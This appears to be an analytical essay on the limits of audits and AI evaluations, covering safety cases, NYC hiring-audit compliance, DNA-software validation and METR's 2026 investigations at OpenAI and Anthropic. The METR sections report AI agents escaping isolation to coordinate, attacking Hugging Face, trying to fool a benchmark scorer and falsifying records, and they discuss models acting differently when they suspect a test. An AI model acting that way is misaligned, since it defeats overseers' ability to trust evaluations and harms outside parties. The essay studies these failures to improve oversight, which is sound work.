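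Finally, the auditee may adapt to the check. In one case modelled by Ghanem and Al-Bander, a regulator appoints an auditor whose tools have nothing in common with the auditee's, but the auditor has only the provider's own logs to work from. On their assumed figures, the audit exposes 86% of one kind of fault, all of a second kind, and none of two other kinds that such logs cannot reveal. The average is 46.5%, but an auditee that can choose where to hide a fault can pick a kind the audit never exposes. Few developers would plant faults, but any developer can work on what it knows the auditor will measure and neglect the rest. Unpredictable checks are a partial defence. If auditors have time for only two areas out of ten and announce which two, they will miss any fault in the other eight, whereas choosing at random on the day gives every fault a 20% chance of falling in an area they examine.

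### Safety cases

Safety engineers use safety cases to pass doubts upward along with the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to railways, oil platforms, cars and healthcare.

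The argument is a tree. Its top claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", is supported by narrower claims, and those are supported by evidence. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, a step can also have a side-claim stating when it holds, so a limit such as "in English only" stays attached to the claim it limits. Reviewers search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. Until someone refutes a defeater or explicitly accepts it as a remaining doubt, every claim above it counts as unsupported. This is a good remedy for lost qualifications, as long as the overseer looks below the top claim.

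Confidence in the top claim of a safety case is hard to quantify. Barrett and colleagues tried to do so for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim, that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, depended on seven components, such as whether monitoring would detect every new attack within a day. They assigned each component an illustrative probability. Multiplying these gave 20% confidence in the claim, and a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gave zero. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in every component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues expect that to be very difficult for claims about frontier AI, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

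Part of the trouble is that, if every claim has to hold, each additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a sketchy one. Multiplying also assumes that the components are independent, but the same team and budget may support both the monitoring and the shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both methods that Barrett and colleagues used, but no longer recommend either for general use. Their new method depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other. When two different kinds of evidence address the same worry, confidence can rise on the way up the tree, much as it does with checkers in parallel.

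A more basic criticism is that hardly anyone has checked whether such numbers are right. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 proposals for NASA. The proposals usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer, not an experiment or a comparison with past cases. Graydon and Holloway altered some examples slightly and got implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples, which is encouraging but not the validation Graydon and Holloway asked for.

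Numerical estimates can also lead people to disregard better judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

The extra effort is a weaker objection. Practitioners name it as a major barrier. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates it at 13 to 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts, depending on the method. That estimate assumes an average of five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence, which is optimistic for something like a set of pathogen transcripts. Even several times as many hours would add little to the cost of a $1 million audit.

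Numbers are easier to defend for a single piece of evidence than for a whole safety case. Assurance 2.0 weighs a piece of evidence with the same comparison of probabilities that Goldman applies to experts' reports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the result of using this general approach on a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities. The test tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, that the model lacked the stealth of a top human and lacked basic situational awareness in the forms that would matter in deployment. An overseer can ask for the same comparison on any test in a report, starting with how likely the model would have been to pass if it were dangerous.

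## What do algorithmic audits tell those who rely on them?

Regulators, courts and the public already rely on audits of AI systems that are much narrower than frontier models, such as software that scores job applicants or analyses DNA. These audits often address a narrower question than the one their readers want answered. For instance, an audit can report accurate figures about hiring software without establishing whether the employer using it discriminates.

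### Missing audits in New York City

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144, the city's law on bias audits of hiring software, in July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

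The other 373 employers published no audit, but that doesn't mean they broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies rent the same program for scoring CVs. One interviews whoever scores highest, while the other's recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience. Only the first company needs an audit, but an outsider can't see how either one uses the score.

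An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or chosen not to publish an unfavourable one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The public can count the employers that visibly complied but not the violators. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

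The audits that employers publish may not be typical either. The study collected 386 impact ratios between groups' selection rates, and only nine were below 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not a legal test of discrimination. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said many of the tools on the market, if not most, had ratios below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

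Employers have an obvious reason to withhold unfavorable audits. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone suing under other laws that prohibit discrimination. Breaking the city's law costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A company's lawyers may well consider that the smaller risk. The interviews cannot show how many audits employers have withheld, but readers of the published ones should assume that the worst results are under-represented.

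### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a large share of reports can include a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

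The audits had more serious problems than low ratios. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. That group's true selection rate then lies between two limits:

selected / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

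Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 60 applicants did not state their sex. If those 60 were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 out of 160, or 25%, and the ratio would fall to 0.5. If they were all women and all advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.25. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the missing numbers could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%. These results show that a ratio of 0.85 establishes little when it leaves out many applicants, but they don't show that the tools were biased.

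For tools that give scores, the required calculation can also miss disparities in who gets an interview. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates equal rates. If the employer then interviews the top 20 and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, and the audit would not reveal it.

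Some audits contained little or no information about the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and it was often impossible to tell how much came from the employer posting the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. The results of such an audit would not depend on whether the tool was biased, so by Goldman's measure they have no weight as evidence.

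The rules allowed much of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, points out that the city left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may even leave out particular periods of historical data if it discloses the choice.

Companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions from the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

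### How well the city checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

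Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and whether employers had posted the results properly. (Both write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and produced the ones with the duplicated results.) The department could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about the technical points, but DLA Piper says the department neither did so nor used its own formal enforcement workbook. Lack of expertise therefore explains only part of the failure, especially as checking whether a company has posted its audit doesn't require a statistician.

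The 17 problems are potential violations, and the department declined to commit to investigating them fully, so the number of real violations is unknown. The 32 companies were also unusually cooperative. The department chose them from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review could not have found an employer that should have published an audit but had not.

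The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. When state auditors made test complaints through the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a small number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most callers cannot get through and applicants cannot tell whether the law covers the software that rejected them.

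The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including consulting the technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. That reason is weaker now, because the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, so the department may be able to ask an employer how it uses a score, which a job seeker or a student cannot do.

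Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. If the state auditors are right, null compliance limits what the public can find out much more than what the department can.

### DNA software that meets the standard

Probabilistic genotyping software estimates whether a particular person's DNA is in a sample that may contain several people's. It produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000, for example, means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed to the sample as if the defendant did not. According to its makers, STRmix, one of the two leading programs, was in use at 91 American laboratories by March 2025.

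A laboratory must test the software in an "internal validation" before using it in criminal cases. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat these validations as audits, although the laboratory is checking a system it wants to use and is therefore both auditee and technical intermediary. They compared five published validations of STRmix, from four laboratories, with ASB 018, an American standard from 2020. All five could pass as compliant, but none used the errors it found to rule out types of sample for which the software was unreliable, which the researchers consider a main purpose of the standard.

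One gap they found concerns the number of people in a DNA mixture. For example, a swab from a shoe might contain DNA from five people, including the defendant.

1. The analyst must tell the software how many people contributed. In a real case nobody knows, and relatives or even strangers share some of the same genetic markers, so five people can look like four. The analyst enters four.
2. The software calculates a likelihood ratio for the defendant on the assumption that there were four contributors. The wrong number can change the ratio a great deal.
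3. Before using the software, the laboratory had measured its error rates on mixtures it made from known people's DNA. In those tests it entered the true number of contributors, as the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories did.
4. In a separate exercise, the laboratory entered numbers that were too high or too low and noted whether the likelihood ratio rose or fell. It did not measure how often this led to a wrong answer.
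5. The standard requires a laboratory to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong number. It does not require the laboratory to measure accuracy with the numbers its analysts would actually enter, so the validation can comply.
6. At trial, the judge learns that the validation met a national standard and takes its error rates as a guide to the result in this case.

The judge would be wrong, because those rates describe the software when it is given the correct number of contributors. New York City's laboratory used analysts' estimates when it validated a later version of STRmix. The analysts underestimated the number in 25 of the 40 five-person samples, and the laboratory noted that several false negatives, in which the software pointed away from a person whose DNA was present, occurred in such samples. A court relying on a test that used the true numbers would not know how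 often these mistakes happen. They could help a guilty defendant, or hurt an innocent one by clearing the person the defendant says was really there.

Courts give weight to compliance with standards. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court found that a genotyping program complied with standards from the publisher of ASB 018 and from another body, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. Jin and colleagues do not link this case to any of the five validations.

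The researchers also read the standard as generously as they could, to find out what it would allow. An accreditation body might be stricter. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five predate it. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, and five reports are a small sample of perhaps a hundred. These are good reasons not to conclude that laboratories in general test badly. They weaken the criticism of the standard less, since its wording does allow a laboratory to test the software and the analyst's judgement separately.

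The validations also lacked a clear definition of failure. Maryland's laboratory found that false positives reached 1.3% at most and false negatives 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It did not specify beforehand what rate would be too high, although ISO/IEC's definition of an audit calls for this. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a false negative rate of 25% would also have counted as expected.

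### Auditing a platform's account of its own risks

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act cover far more than a few ratios, but a favourable opinion means only that the platform complied with its duties, not that its algorithms are harmless. One of those duties is to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health.

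Suppose a video platform finds that its recommendation algorithm steers some teenagers towards extreme dieting, and it carefully documents and reports the problem. The auditor could properly conclude that the platform had met its duty to assess the risk. The platform must also take reasonable measures to reduce the risk, but these may leave much of it in place. A parent who hears only that the platform passed an independent audit might reasonably think the risk is smaller than it is.

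The auditor also has a lot of room to decide what counts as a diligent assessment. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that the Act requires platforms to assess their algorithms but doesn't specify how. A platform might run experiments with thousands of simulated accounts or mainly interview its own engineers, and the two methods would reveal very different things. The paper warns that traditional auditing firms may reduce ambitious technical work to standard procedures, and that subcontracting and tight timetables may weaken it further. These warnings are forecasts based on the legal texts, firms' consultation responses and their advertised services, not findings about completed audits.

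The Act also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain data from large platforms to study systemic risks. Because they propose their own projects, they can investigate whether the algorithm steers teenagers towards dieting videos, even if the auditor only checked whether the platform had a process for finding out. But their access depends on what the platform can supply, and nobody has to study any particular risk, so their research complements the audit but does not replace it.

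### How "audited" comes to mean "sound"

In the hiring case, the question narrows at almost every step. An applicant wants to know whether an employer will treat her fairly. The city's law requires the audit to cover race and sex but not disability or age, and to test the software but not the recruiter who reads its scores. The employer decides whether its software is covered, and the data may come largely from other companies. The auditor then reports a ratio, which may be correct. The vendor announces that an independent audit has found no bias, and the applicant takes this as an answer to her original question.

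The misunderstanding can arise without anyone in the chain lying, so penalties for false statements won't prevent it. More expertise would help the overseer, but a layperson can detect some of the narrowing by asking what result would have counted as a failure. New York's law doesn't define a failing impact ratio, and the laboratories had not clearly defined failure for the DNA validations. An overseer who gets no answer can still use the figures in the report but should ignore the word "passed".

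A layperson can also ask exactly what the auditor tested. Testing STRmix is different from testing how a particular lab's analysts use it, and testing a hiring tool is different from testing one company's use of it with its own cut-off score. The difference is easy to overlook because the product usually has the same name in the audit report and in the decision that relies on it.

### Why keep imperfect audits?

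A bad audit can mislead people, but if it is public, a more careful reader can use it to find problems. Jin and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system, and a judge who knew that nobody had validated a DNA program would at least be suspicious of it. But Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the random scores and missing applicants only because New York's law made employers publish audits, and the state auditors needed the same documents to discover how poorly the city had checked them.

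Requiring audits can also change what companies do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply with the law. It is less clear whether this helped applicants, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who judge them instead.

The best evidence that imperfect audits can be useful comes from courts. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded results from genotyping software because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' own validations had established. Even if the validations had other faults, the laboratories had documented that range, so a judge with no training in genetics could check whether a sample fell within it. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court made a similar comparison and admitted some of the evidence while excluding the rest.

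Modest changes to the rules would make audits more useful in this way. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file their audits in a central public repository and keep the old ones available, because some employers and auditors had overwritten last year's audit with this year's at the same web address. Even a full repository would not show who should have filed, so a city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses scoring software and, if it believes the law does not apply, why. In the DNA case, Jin and colleagues want the standard to require each laboratory to specify the range of samples it intends to analyse and define acceptable performance. If laboratories had to do this before testing, they could no longer call whatever they found "as expected".

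## What can outside evaluators of frontier models verify?

Anyone with the data can repeat a hiring audit's calculation, but evaluators of frontier models often study past events, or models they can't run, through records that the developer's staff collected. METR did this at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Each time, it described its access in unusual detail, so readers can distinguish what its staff saw from what they accepted on the company's word.

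### Six days at OpenAI

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the benchmark's automated scorer.

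The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.

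OpenAI decided which records to collect, so the investigators needed to know what was missing. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that read the board and did something other than intrude. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

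The investigators then checked this larger set against the board by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they could read only a little over 90% of that activity.

This is a practical way to address part of the completeness problem by using one record to look for gaps in another. But even if the investigators had traced all 100 sampled messages to agents in the set, agents outside it could still have written about 3% of the board's messages (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The check also doesn't cover messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the same internal system. METR found the estimate consistent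 with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully. METR also relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though it noticed no sign of redaction.

Agents also introduced errors by falsifying entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but more skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so 7% is a minimum.

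Three people could not have read the material in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked in places. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while, and the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the summaries too charitable. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it lied in its analysis. (A later section deals with the general problem of using a model to examine itself.)

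The investigators misread things too. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. They would not have found this out if the investigation had ended after two days, as OpenAI and METR had first planned.

### How independent was the investigation?

Most of the reasons to call the investigation less than independent come from METR's own disclosures. OpenAI set the dates in scope and agreed on the seven questions with the investigators. METR had earlier proposed questions similar to six of them, but OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. A company might well want that question answered, since a "yes" moves some of the blame from the model to the benchmark. METR did find that the impossible tasks had pushed agents towards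 cheating, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the specified way.

The agreement left out several questions a regulator would probably ask. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The scope also excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

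OpenAI also influenced the text. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report had contained more than a hundred. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. Critics who pointed to personal ties between evaluators and laboratories, such as one investigator's marriage, could therefore cite these influences on the report as well.

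The best argument that OpenAI wanted more than a reassuring report is that it extended METR's access twice. When the first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited the team back to clear them up. When the second report described the transcripts as incomplete, OpenAI supplied the larger set. METR substantially revised its account each time. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit or ignored the complaint about missing transcripts.

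The extensions are good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, and they made the findings much more reliable. But OpenAI could have refused them, so they don't show that the investigators were independent of it. METR reached its own conclusions on the seven questions but could not freely choose which questions to investigate, so the report is not a verdict on OpenAI's handling of the incident.

Readers can check very little of this account themselves. The benchmark's paper is public, and Hugging Face presumably has logs of its side of the attack. OpenAI's published report drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check the claims in it.

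### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team was not unanimous.

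The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, these scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analysis choices, such as assuming a different distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

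The result depends heavily on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of internal models rule out an interpretation that the released models alone could support, in which there was one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. But METR did not produce those scores. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so Lam and colleagues would call this part of the work indirect verification. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and that the findings may not carry over to more complex real-world work.

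METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders have been able to dispute this figure even without the internal data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this compute deserves part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

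software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would multiply progress by only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46, a little under half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use to test ideas. The dispute is also partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could fairly count the resulting progress as due to AI. Internal compute figures would help resolve the rest of the disagreement, but Anthropic lists compute among the commercially sensitive information it can't share publicly.

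Two events during the work also affect how far readers should rely on it. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is reasonable in such a small field, though the reviewer belonged to the same organisation.

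### Disclosing what a company removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms described earlier let METR disclose this, which it does in a redaction summary at the top of the report. A table further down lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk.

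The summary has to work even when the two sides disagree about wording. At OpenAI, the investigators first looked for a description of each redaction that both sides could accept. If the two sides could not agree on how to describe an important redaction, readers would at least learn from the statement at the top that it existed. That makes it hard for a company to hide a redaction by objecting to every description of it.

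A warning like this is informative only if the evaluator doesn't attach it to every report. METR's earlier statements were much more reassuring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no important information was missing beyond what the text noted, and the Hugging Face report carried nearly the same sentence. METR could have used that sentence again in November, so readers can infer from its omission that the Anthropic report was different.

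Disclosure also gives the company a reason to redact less, because heavy redaction attracts attention, as when Bot Mutiny put it in a headline. But METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its own future access.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds and said the details were commercially sensitive. The safety argument is serious, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing ways to accelerate it could add to the danger. But withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed to any particular redaction.

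Even when a redaction is disclosed, readers can't tell whether the missing evidence supports or weakens the conclusion. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The redacted evidence could have made METR more confident on some points and less on others. METR's control of the conclusion is some protection here, because its evaluators could still take an alarming chart into account if the company removed it from the report.

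### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest disagreement between METR and Anthropic came from a companion review of Anthropic's risk report. The risk report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the speed had doubled.

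METR had also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

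Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, writes in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold appears to have been crossed already.

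Anthropic's public statement fairly represented its central estimate but conveyed the uncertainty poorly, because no method described in METR's report could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. When such a small difference decides whether a threshold is crossed, the overseer needs the estimate and its range more than the company's yes-or-no answer. A reader of the public report could not discover the gap between the two versions, but an evaluator with access to both could find it in an afternoon. Comparing private documents with public ones may be among the most useful things an embedded evaluator can do.

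METR had already disagreed with Anthropic publicly in May, when it reviewed the same section of the company's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected in particular to a survey of employees' use of the model, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and accurate answers were difficult to get. Publishing two critical reviews is evidence that METR's access had not made it deferential. It doesn't establish that METR was right either time, since nobody outside can compare its judgement with a known answer.

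### When the model recognises the test

An evaluator with complete, unredacted records can still be misled if the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this in every such case, and the figure alone does not show that it changed its behaviour. But an evaluator could be confident that the model suspected nothing in very few cases.

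A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. Recall peralice's small experiment, in which telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its use of a forbidden shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. Suppose a model had exactly those two rates, depending on whether it suspected a test, and suspected one 96% of the time. The evaluator would observe

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%

and might report a rate of 8% for a model that would take the shortcut about a third of the time in ordinary use. The inputs come from different models and different tests, so this illustrates the problem without estimating it for any real system.

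An evaluator could try to correct the figure by counting only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. Out of 1,000 runs, that would leave 40, and a rate of 34% measured on 40 runs has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The model might also have noticed the test in many of those 40 runs without saying so, since Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests far more often than it disclosed doing so.

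More runs of the same test would reduce the margin of error but not the bias. A second evaluator probably wouldn't help much either if the model could recognize its tests as artificial just as easily, because the model's response to artificial tests could make both teams miss the same problems. Records of ordinary use are more promising because they come from settings with fewer signs that the model is being tested, and embedded evaluators can ask for them. But dangerous situations that rarely arise in ordinary use will rarely appear in these records.

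The Hugging Face incident shows that awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. The agents knew they were working on ExploitGym and had read its paper. They came to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, and at least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, but the agents' belief in it still damaged the evidence that investigators later had to use.

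The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out motives, and fortunately the agents did not seem interested in disguising it. That may have been partly because some agents doubted that anyone was recording it. Evaluators cannot assume that models will be as open when they expect people to read their reasoning.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. An evaluator who only administers the benchmark would see the same good score whether the model is aligned or has learned to game the test. To tell which, the evaluator would need to know what the model was trained on, which is the kind of information developers most want to keep private.

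### What a reader learns without the evidence

A trusted summary can still change a reasonable person's mind, but only up to a limit, which can be calculated with Goldman's comparison of probabilities. Suppose a sound evaluator has a 95% chance of reporting that research doubled in speed if it did, and a 5% chance if it did not. The report is then 19 times as likely if the speed doubled, so a reader who started at even odds would end up 95% confident.

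Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluator's judgement on this subject is worthless, in which case it would report a doubling half the time whatever the truth. The ratio becomes

(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6

and the reader's confidence reaches only 86%. Stronger evidence behind the redactions would hardly help. If a sound evaluator never made a mistake, the ratio would still be only 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, because the reader's doubt is about the evaluator. Publishing the evidence would let other experts examine the judgement and reduce that doubt.

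METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers do have some reasons to trust its honesty. METR took no payment, published its disagreements, and explained how its estimate might be wrong in either direction. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding was not simply what they had hoped or feared to see. Only this last reason also bears on the evaluators' accuracy.

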